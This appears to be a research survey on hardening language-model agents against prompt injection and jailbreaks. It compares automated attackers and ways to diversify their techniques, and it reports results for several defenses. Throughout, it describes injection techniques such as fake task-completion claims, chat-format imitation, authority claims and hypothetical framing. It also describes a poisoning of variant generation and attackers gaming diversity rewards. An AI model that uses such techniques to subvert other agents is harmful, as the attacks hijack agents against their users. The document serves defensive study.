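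To find out whether a model needs more training images, a developer can run the training attack on both the training images and new ones. A large difference in robust accuracy means that it does. In Wang and colleagues' experiment without generated data, this difference was almost 60 points at the end of training. If the difference is small but the model fails against unfamiliar attacks of similar strength, more images are unlikely to help, and the developer should widen the set of training attacks instead.

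## Large collections of language-model attacks with few techniques

In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues tested whether an automated attacker that breaks more of a language-model agent's training tasks also produces better data for training a defense.

They compared the collections of attacks that RL-Hammer and PISmith had built up by attacking two undefended models on the 560 training tasks from AgentDyn, a set of multi-step agent tasks.

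| Target model | Attacker | Tasks broken at least once | Attacks collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 385 (68.75%) | 7,132 |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 187 (33.39%) | 4,282 |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 153 (27.32%) | 1,783 |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 141 (25.18%) | 1,671 |

He and colleagues then hardened each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given the task with the injection and learns to repeat the actions that the undefended model took on the clean version. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the attacked task and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

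They tested the eight hardened models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three held-out attacks: ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and the two search attacks, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and the genetic search. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
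| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 10 (25.0%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 8 (20.0%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 5 (12.5%) | 6 (15.0%) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four settings, but only one gap exceeds two tasks, and smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The two Llama-8B collections were also nearly equal in size, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of size. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith's collection was two thirds larger, and training on it gave a much weaker defense with reinforcement learning but a slightly stronger one with supervised fine-tuning. So a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defense, but the study doesn't show that it makes the defense worse.

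Besides the variety of their attacks, the attackers differ in their training methods and in how many candidate injections they generate for a task at each step (32 for RL-Hammer and 16 for PISmith). Some of the difference in robustness may also come from caution, since an agent that gives up more often has fewer chances to carry out an injected instruction. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 53 of 97 clean tasks, compared with 59 after training on PISmith's and 60 with no defense. Caution probably matters even more for Llama-8B, which completed only 15 or 16 clean tasks after supervised fine-tuning, down from 39.

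The 40 test tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because He and colleagues chose them from tasks on which a fixed attack had already succeeded against undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore don't describe AgentDojo as a whole.

They attribute the results to PISmith using a few techniques on more tasks. Attacks can have a high success rate but little variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment with ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. A version that only refined attacks that already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

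### Why attackers settle on one technique

RL-Hammer and PISmith both learn by group relative policy optimization. The attacker writes a group of injections for the same task, and each one earns a reward $r$ of 1 if the agent carries out the injected instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The training program compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

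It then makes injections with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely.

Suppose four of 16 injections succeed, three with a familiar technique and one with a new technique. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets $A = 1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.58$. The success with the new technique is reinforced no more than each success with the familiar one, so the familiar technique gets three times the total reinforcement and will probably be even more common in the next group. A technique can therefore become dominant just because the attacker found it first, even if others work equally well.

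A reward for success alone leads to mode collapse. Once all 16 injections in a group succeed, every reward equals the group's mean, so the group has no effect on training and nothing pushes the attacker to try another technique.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, describes an attacker that ended up adding the same kind of polite opening and closing to its instructions. Wen et al. note that the template could then be reused without the attacker model. In other training runs, the attacker settled on different techniques, including commanding the agent to abandon its original task.

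Damianakis and Psounis list similar cases. Two of the seven strategies in PIMiner, one of the tools they tested, supply about 80% of the examples its attacking model learns from. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, converged on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender.

### Diversity rewards that rewording can satisfy

One possible remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. Wen and colleagues tried four such rewards, based on wording or on the meaning of the whole text. Measured diversity rose, but often because the attacker changed letter case or put irrelevant text before the injection.

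*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes the two most common measures. The first is word overlap, usually computed with BLEU, a machine-translation score based on how many short runs of words a text shares with earlier texts. BLEU usually multiplies together the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that are shared. An attacker that replaces every fourth word with a synonym leaves no four-word run intact, so the score falls to zero even though three quarters of the words are the same. If the program treats capital and small letters as different, changing the case of those words has the same effect.

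The second measure uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The reward grows with the distance between the injections' vectors. But each vector represents the whole injection, including parts unrelated to the technique. In a simple model where a text's vector is the average of its parts' vectors, two copies of one attack have a similarity of 1, which falls to 0.5 if the attacker adds a different unrelated passage of equal weight to each copy.

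Details of the task have the same effect. He and colleagues point out that email addresses and account numbers can dominate the comparison, so injections that use the same technique on different tasks look different. Two injections on the same subject can also be close together even if they work in different ways. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* warns that spreading out the embeddings doesn't necessarily produce different styles of attack.

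*PISmith* (2026) uses a third approach, a bonus for entropy, which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many possible next words or word fragments. Entropy can be high even if the attacker uses only one technique. For example, choosing among four equally likely synonyms at each of 20 places gives 2 bits of entropy per choice and about a trillion different texts, all with the same technique. PISmith also lowers the bonus once its average success passes a threshold, which, as He and colleagues note, reduces exploration as soon as the attacker has found something that works.

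In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues tested two entropy methods on jailbreak attackers they had trained at Microsoft. PISmith's adaptive bonus improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The second method held entropy stable, but the attacker kept using the same dominant technique. They concluded that the reward probably has to measure techniques directly.

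### Building a dictionary of techniques

He and colleagues compare techniques with a method they adapted from research on jailbreaks. It first describes how each attack works and then looks for components that many descriptions share:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and writes one or more descriptions of how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector of length 1.
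3. An algorithm learns 32 component vectors, called the dictionary, that can approximately reproduce all the descriptions, using only a few components for each.
4. For each component, the program finds the descriptions most closely related to it. A language model uses them to write a name and an explanation, and the program merges components that are nearly the same.

Step 3 solves

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{2}\|X - D\Gamma\|_F^2 + \alpha \sum_{k,j} |\Gamma_{kj}|$$

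The columns of $X$ are the description vectors, the columns of $D$ are the components, and $\Gamma$ contains the weights for combining them. Each component has length at most 1. The first term measures the error in reproducing the descriptions. The second term adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ controls how strong this push is.

One component the method found is a claim that the current task is finished, followed by new instructions. Another presents the attacker's goal as an item in the agent's own workflow. An injection can combine both, so the method represents each injection as a mixture of components instead of assigning it to one category.

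To score a new attack, the program describes it in the same way and finds the few components that best reproduce each description. A component's vector can be loosely related to a technique the component doesn't contain, so a second language model reads the explanations of the top five components and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack. The program rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the attack's descriptions to get what He and colleagues call the Explainability Score.

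The grading model splits a technique into parts, gives critical parts a weight of 2 and other parts a weight of 1, and adds up the weights of the parts the dictionary explains. Suppose a technique has two critical parts and one minor part, and the dictionary explains everything except one critical part. It covers three fifths of the weight, which earns a rating of 2. The grader subtracts a point for the missing critical part, so the final score is 0. A score of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean the dictionary explains a fifth of the attack.

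### Early plateaus

He and colleagues used this score to check whether the two attackers kept finding new techniques. They sorted each collection by discovery time and, at intervals of 25 training steps, built a new dictionary from all the attacks found up to that point. They then measured how well each of nine dictionaries explained ChatInject, which neither attacker had seen.

If an attacker keeps discovering techniques relevant to ChatInject, the score should rise. RL-Hammer's score leveled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stalled or drifted down after the first 50 steps, even though its collection of attacks kept growing. An attacker that He and colleagues rewarded for new techniques improved for longer.

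PISmith's decline also shows a weakness of the score, which can fall as a collection grows even though adding attacks can't reduce the collection's coverage of techniques. He et al. suggest that repeated techniques dominate the error that the algorithm minimizes. With only 32 components, the dictionary may then describe common techniques in more detail and drop rare ones. The score therefore depends partly on how often each technique appears.

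The result also depends on the choice of test attack. ChatInject relies mainly on imitating chat formatting, so a collection could contain many other techniques and still explain it poorly. The language models used for describing and grading are small, with 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and He and colleagues haven't compared the grades with human judgments. The plateaus are good evidence that the attackers stopped finding techniques related to ChatInject, but they don't show how many techniques either collection contains.

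Five months before *PIPETTE*, the same four researchers examined whether later attacks are worse training data (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). They divided an RL-Hammer run into five phases of 50 steps and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. They also scored the attacks against a fixed dictionary of known techniques, so a high score here meant the attacks were familiar.

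The score rose from 0.797 in the first phase to 0.860 in the last. ChatInject succeeded on 20.0% of tasks against a defender trained on the first phase's attacks and 25.0% against one trained on the last phase's. When the researchers added a reward for unfamiliar techniques, the score fell from 0.777 to 0.659 and ChatInject's success rate fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. Most of that improvement made up for the higher starting rate, since the two runs' final defenders differed by only five percentage points. Both runs are still consistent with the idea that repeated techniques add little.

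### Coverage when the number of attacks is fixed

To separate the effect of technique coverage from that of quantity, a developer has to hold the number of training attacks constant and vary only the number of techniques. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this for jailbreaks in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, the paper from which He and colleagues took the dictionary method. Damianakis and Psounis report that robustness to unseen attacks improved as coverage increased at a fixed training size. This design is better suited to the question than the comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer, which also differ in collection size and in the attackers' training methods.

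*Adversarial Déjà Vu* also found that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine techniques from earlier ones. Covering more techniques is therefore more valuable than their number suggests. Ten techniques form 45 possible pairs, and a defense that has learned to resist each technique may already be prepared for many of the pairs. This reasoning doesn't apply to a technique whose components are all new, and it is unclear whether findings about jailbreaks carry over to prompt injection, where the agent has to keep working.

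### Training on two templates

In their June paper, He and colleagues added prompt injections that RL-Hammer had generated against Qwen3-4B to a training set of fixed attacks. The added injections clustered around two templates, which AgentDojo calls "important messages" and "tool knowledge". After supervised fine-tuning on the combined set, the success rate of InjecAgent, an attack not in the training set, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, or from about 108 to 129 of 420 tasks.

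Damianakis and Psounis cite this as a case where adding clustered attacks to the training set made a model more vulnerable, but the fixed attacks or the fine-tuning method could have caused the rise instead. The 25.7% rate is for the undefended model, so the experiment compares no training with training on the whole set. It doesn't include a model trained on the fixed attacks alone.

The average success rate across five test attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but this doesn't show whether the defense improved against unfamiliar attacks, because the five included the two templates in RL-Hammer's attacks. If training had stopped those two completely, the other three would still have averaged 32.7%, compared with 32.4% before training. If the two templates still worked on some tasks, the average for the other three was lower than 32.7%.

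The model resisted the genetic search somewhat better after training, with 16 of 40 tasks broken, down from 23. It also completed fewer clean tasks, 49.5% compared with 61.9% before training. As with the hardened models in *PIPETTE*, part of the gain in resistance may come from the agent finishing less work.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can also leave commercial models vulnerable to other attacks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained a model to recognize injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

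A defense can sometimes generalize from very few kinds of attack. SecAlign uses two simple types of injection to train a model to prefer responses that ignore the injected instruction. In the June experiments, its successor Meta-SecAlign reduced the average success rate of the five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.5%, a much larger reduction than fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks achieved. The average for six adaptive attacks fell from 32.1% to 12.5%. The training method therefore matters as well as the range of attacks in the training data. However, other adaptive attackers have since broken Meta-SecAlign.

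### Does training the defender at the same time help?

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a jailbreak attacker and a defender in alternating turns of ten steps each, and the attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests. Training the defender should have prevented this by making old techniques stop working, so that the attacker had to find new ones. Against a fixed model, an attacker can keep using the same technique indefinitely.

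The defender improved more on some tests than on others. With the stronger of two attackers, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow range of training attacks may explain the weaker result, but they didn't test this by training a second defender on more varied attacks.

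In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava, also at Microsoft, tried to reproduce the loss of diversity. The experiment used a Qwen2.5-14B attacker, a Phi-4-mini defender and a reward based only on success. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

After each update, the attacker wrote eight jailbreaks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured the average embedding distance $d_b$ between the attacks written for request $b$, and compared it with the distance for the untrained attacker:

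$$\text{diversity retained} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

Before training, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if this ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker had become more effective.

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
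| Diversity retained after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After round 12, adjusted for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Requests on which the first attack worked, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests on which the first attack worked, after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Hypothetical framing, share of successful attacks at the end | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Diversity had fallen by 37% to 39% at round 12, which met the criterion in all three checks, but none of the six checks at rounds 4 and 8 had met it. In two runs diversity first rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 in one and 1.66 in the other, so a developer who had checked only the first few updates would have thought that training made the attacks more varied.

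The result is less certain for two reasons. Tava stopped at round 12 after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold at the previous round's checkpoint, which makes the final confidence intervals too optimistic. The attacks also got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings whatever their technique. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to about 30% and the confidence intervals extended above 0.75, although they stayed below 1.

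Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families of techniques. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But 13 of the untrained attacker's 20 successes (65%) already came from a single family, which asks for the content in another format, such as a summary or a translation. Training may therefore have only changed which family dominated.

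In the individual runs, embedding distance again tracked technique poorly. Runs 1 and 3 lost almost the same amount of diversity by that measure, but run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in one family, while run 3 spread them over four families with shares of 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. This comparison is only approximate because Tava also assigned the families by embedding similarity, without human labels.

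The reproduction confirms that attacks can become more alike even while the defender keeps changing. It doesn't show that this loss of diversity hurts the defender, because Tava didn't test the defenders on held-out attacks. The reproduction also has no comparison run with a fixed defender, so training the defender may have slowed the loss or made no difference.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks using a published list of 35 jailbreak tactics. An attacker trained alone converged on one dominant tactic, while with self-play no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks. But the five most common tactics still made up 99% of the attacks, so the defender almost never faced the other 30.

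### Counting techniques instead of attacks

A developer can check for this problem by sorting a few hundred attacks from a collection by technique. If $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use technique $i$, the effective number of techniques is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The effective number of techniques equals the actual number if all are equally common, and approaches 1 as one technique becomes dominant. At the end of Tava's training, it was about 1.6 for run 1 and 3.9 for run 3. For Self-RedTeam, it was about 4.2. A collection of 7,000 attacks with an effective number of 1.6 gives a defender little more variety of technique than a few hundred attacks with the same proportion of each technique.

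The result depends on the list used for sorting, since a list of 35 tactics can separate attacks that a list of seven families groups together. Developers should therefore compare collections only when they are sorted with the same list, and have a person check a sample of the labels. They should also count rare techniques separately, because $N$ hardly changes when a collection gains a few examples of a new technique, and those examples may be the most useful to train on.

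## Finding more attack techniques at low cost

If an attack generator keeps repeating a few techniques, the developer can reward it for finding new ones, give it a list of techniques to work through, or train it against several defenders. A developer who has seen only a handful of attacks can have a language model write variants of them, or can perturb the defender's internal representations directly instead of using text. Only some of these methods are supported by evidence that they make a defender more robust.

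### Rewarding new techniques

RL-Hammer and PISmith reward a success with a familiar technique as much as one with a new technique. PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues developed to correct this, adds a coverage reward:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is the attack's Explainability Score, which is high if the dictionary already explains its technique. The reward is zero for failed attacks, so the attacker can't collect it by writing unusual nonsense.

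Like RL-Hammer and PISmith, PIPETTE compares each attack with others on the same task. It uses groups of six, compares success and coverage separately, then adds the results with weights of 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage. (A small third reward, for correct formatting, makes no difference if all six attacks are correctly formatted.) Suppose three of the six succeed, two with techniques the dictionary fully explains and one with a technique it doesn't explain at all. The new technique gets a combined score of 2.12 and each familiar success gets 0.78, so the new one is reinforced 2.7 times as strongly. If all six succeed, the new technique still scores higher because of the coverage reward.

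The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps from the old descriptions and those of new attacks that score below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one missing technique and repeat it for the rest of training. Building it only from recent attacks could let the attacker earn the reward again by returning to techniques no longer in the dictionary. Leaving out familiar attacks keeps repeats from dominating the dictionary's 32 components.

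PIPETTE's attacker used 18,000 agent runs per model, slightly more than PISmith's 16,000. It collected 8,299 successful injections against Qwen3-4B, or one per 2.2 runs, the same rate as PISmith. The coverage reward therefore didn't make successes rarer, but it adds computation because language models describe and grade the successful attacks. The grader is more than three times the size of Qwen3-4B.

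He and colleagues trained defenders on each collection and tested them on the same 40 tasks and three held-out attacks as before. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack broke.

| Model and training method | PIPETTE's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 6 | 5 |
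| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 6 | 8 |

PIPETTE's collection gave the best defense in all four settings, but the coverage reward may not be the reason. The collection was also the largest for both models, and PIPETTE's attacker trained on 12 tasks per step while the others trained on four. To isolate the reward's effect, He and colleagues would have to train the same attacker with the coverage weight set to zero and compare equally large samples of its attacks. They haven't published such a test. The closest is their June experiment with a reward for unfamiliar techniques, in which the final defenders differed by only five percentage points.

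### PIPETTE's defender

The complete method also changes how the defender trains. The defender first trains on 384 demonstrations in which the model checks, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. It then goes through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with clean tasks making up a quarter of the training. As before, the main reward is for resisting the injection and finishing the user's task, with a smaller reward for making the checks.

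A single reward for a whole run doesn't tell the agent which step went wrong, and the agent may learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token $y$, a word or word fragment, that the agent writes after reading an injection:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{\pi(y \mid \text{told to follow the injection})}$$

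The two probabilities $\pi$ come from the model itself. During training, the developer knows where the injection is and can add either instruction to the model's input. Tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection get a positive score.

He and colleagues tested these parts on Qwen3-4B, always training on PIPETTE's attacks. This time they ran ChatInject on 420 tasks.

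| Training | ChatInject's attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Main reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

Training with the main reward alone produces nearly all of the fall in attack success, while the checks mostly help the agent finish its work. The share of clean tasks completed rose from 61.86% to 64.95%, but this is a difference of three tasks out of 97 and could be due to chance. On each of the other three models that He and colleagues trained, the number completed changed by one task, rising on Llama-8B and falling on the other two. PIPETTE therefore preserves the agent's usefulness but probably doesn't improve it.

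The next table shows attack success rates before and after the full training. The rate for fixed attacks is an average over five attacks, each tried on 420 tasks. The two adaptive searches ran on 40 tasks.

| Model | Fixed attacks | Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.29% → 0.48% | – | – |
| Llama-8B | 13.48% → 0.43% | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.71% → 0.48% | 40% → 2.5% | 70% → 5% |
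| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.29% → 2.24% | 50% → 5% | 92.5% → 10% |

The success rate of fixed attacks fell below 0.5% for three of the four models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the genetic search broke two tasks against PIPETTE and 12 against SecOPD, another trained defense. PIPETTE's resistance came with some loss of usefulness on this model, where the agent completed 87.5% to 90% of the user's tasks during the searches, down from 97.5%.

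Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter attacker with no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often. Neither search has results for the fully trained Qwen3-4B, the model that improved on clean tasks. PIPETTE collects its attacks only once, against the undefended model, so it misses any weakness that appears during hardening. He and colleagues expect a second round of collection to be difficult because the attacker might succeed too rarely to learn.

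ReTA, which He and colleagues introduced in June, already combined a reward for unfamiliar techniques with a defender that checks its actions against the user's task. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two target models.

### Google DeepMind's practice

Google DeepMind uses a similar reward for Gemini, according to Damianakis and Psounis. They cite its 2025 paper on defending Gemini, which recommends training on a broad variety of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones may not resist new ones. They also cite its 2026 safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes an automated attacker rewarded for fundamentally different ways of manipulating the model, not for new wording. Google DeepMind hasn't published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't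 judge how well the reward works.

The 2026 report gave a general attacker 150 attempts to adapt to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the model held out in 60% of scenarios. It held out in only 36% against an attacker that could use just one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation. The general attacker had evidently not tried that technique hard enough, so a training set needs many techniques and several strong examples of each.

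### Working through a published list

A developer can get wide coverage without training an attacker by using an existing list of techniques. AutoPI works through PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis also created. It sorts prompt injections by how their text is constructed, into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each task, AutoPI does the following:

1. Try one fixed, known attack.
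2. For each of the 132 sub-techniques, give a language model its definition and usually an example, and have it write a short injection for this task.
3. Rewrite each failed injection up to three times with the same sub-technique. A second language model reads what the agent did and explains why the attempt failed.

This takes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per task. AutoPI needs no access to the target's parameters, so it also works on commercial models.

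On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI's successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques. PIMiner covered 22 techniques, and Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo covered 21 each. Without its rewriting step, AutoPI still covered 26 techniques, more than any of the other tools, although it had only 230 successes and they had up to 788. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority, while no technique appeared in more than 72% of AutoPI's successes.

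The comparison favors AutoPI because it writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to measure coverage. To limit this bias, they had a language model label each attack from its text alone, without knowing which tool wrote it. They also compared equal samples of 98 successful attacks, which narrowed AutoPI's lead. It covered 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On an embedding-based measure that doesn't use the list, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied on tasks that the fixed attack couldn't break. Over all tasks, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's with one embedding model and more varied with another.

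Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI covered nine techniques in the six tasks it broke, and Climbing the Hill covered seven in the five it broke. With so few successful attacks, this range of techniques doesn't help much.

Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether its wider coverage leads to a better defense. Their main run would also have made a small training set, because AutoPI stopped at its first success on each task and produced only about 400 working attacks in 96 GPU-hours. A developer who wants training data should let AutoPI continue through the whole list on every task, which takes more attempts but can produce several techniques per task.

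A list also can't supply techniques that nobody has added to it. In these experiments AutoPI used one sub-technique per injection, while the typical hand-written attack combines three techniques. To find techniques missing from the list, developers could use AutoPI's successes as the starting dictionary for a coverage reward like PIPETTE's, so that the attacker earns the reward mainly for techniques outside the list. Neither group has tried this.

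### Training against many defenders

OpenAI took a much more expensive approach, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red is an attacking model that trains at the same time as the models it attacks. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place for the attack, usually a single tool result.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies how it responds, and submits one final attack.
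3. The program rejects the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise it inserts the attack and lets the defender continue.
4. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task. The program then updates both models.

Early versions often collapsed against a single defender even though the defender was learning too, as in Tava's experiment. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn were also more likely to collapse, and they did worse against other models.

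Wallace and colleagues found that attacks became varied again when the attacker faced many defenders, especially ones that resisted different types of attack. One technique is enough to beat a single defender. But if each of nine defenders has one weakness that the others don't share, an attacker that uses only one technique succeeds in one ninth of its attempts, while an attacker that learns to recognize each defender's weakness can succeed every time.

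To check this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual models. But the same technique can also need different wording for different models. Wallace and colleagues judged how varied the attacks were by reading them, without counting techniques, so GPT-Red's coverage can't be compared with AutoPI's or PIPETTE's.

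OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. None of the competition's human-written attacks worked. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of chat attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It did much worse on attacks and types of task kept out of training than in the competition scenarios, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

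These results don't show how much GPT-Red contributed, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, and models since GPT-5.2 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence from a smaller experiment, in which they trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen language model, the same kind of model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that learned during training. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to held-out direct prompt injections.

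Most of the tests on GPT-5.6 also use attacks from GPT-Red, so a technique GPT-Red never found would be missing from both training and testing. The human-written attacks are a partial check, but people wrote them against older models. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images and attacks spread over several messages.

GPT-Red's training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, which few developers could afford. But the experiment with nine frozen defenders suggests that a developer could use less computation by training a small attacker against several open models hardened in different ways, without training the defenders. PIPETTE's attacker trained against only one frozen model, so adding differently hardened models would be a natural extension.

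### Writing variants of observed attacks

A developer who finds a new jailbreak in use may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough to train a guard, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks suspected attacks. They gave a language model the example, had it summarize how the attack worked, and then had it write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They built the guard's training set with 1,000 attempts for each of six types of attack.

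With one observed example per attack type, the trained guard reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6% on average across three language models. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, such as a request hidden in a different code, by 93.6%. The guard blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

Peng and colleagues also measured how much the variants helped. When they trained the guard only on the observed examples, repeated to make the training set equally large, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Akhtar and colleagues and Borkar and colleagues did not make this comparison when they mixed image perturbations. The choice of model that wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered attack success by about 40%, though not every stronger model did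 better than the one before it.

Rewriting a jailbreak for new requests still gives the defender only one technique. The altered versions in the test came from the same six types as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guard would stop a seventh type. Rapid response also requires the developer to notice an attack that has already worked. Peng and colleagues warn that the approach may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could do serious damage. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the updated guard.

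Another weakness is that an attacker can supply the example, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) found. In its tests, the collected jailbreak contained a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. The resulting guard wrongly blocked 98% of harmless prompts about professional law. Using Meta-SecAlign to write the variants lowered this to 0%, but *Rapid Poison* predicts that automated attacks will find injections that work on any such model. Developers should therefore read a sample of the variants and test the guard on harmless prompts before deploying it.

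### Perturbing internal representations

Text attacks are slow to compute because text has no small steps. An attacker can nudge a pixel along a gradient, but has to replace a token with a different one and run the model again to see whether the change helped. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid this by attacking the embeddings, the vectors into which a language model converts tokens before processing them. As *MixAT* (2025) defines it, such a continuous attack solves

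$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \log P(\hat{y} \mid e_x + \delta)$$

Here $e_x$ contains the embeddings of a harmful request, $\hat{y}$ is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The norm bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, as it does for images. The developer can find $\delta$ with a few gradient steps and then train the model to refuse the perturbed request.

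Xhonneux and Günnemann describe continuous attacks as orders of magnitude more efficient than attacking text. For example, a text search that tries 100 replacements in each of 100 rounds runs the model 10,000 times per prompt. If each gradient takes as much computation as three runs, a continuous attack with ten gradient steps takes about as much as 30 runs, so the text search takes over 300 times as much computation. The actual ratio depends on the text attack and the number of steps.

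Xhonneux and Günnemann's training method adds harmless examples so that the model stays useful. A second version replaces these with preference training, in which the model learns to favor one answer over another. They found that robustness to continuous perturbations can carry over to attacks in real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified model to explain why. In that model, allowing larger perturbations in training improves the guaranteed robustness to text attacks. The paper also tests an improved method on six language models and six jailbreak attacks.

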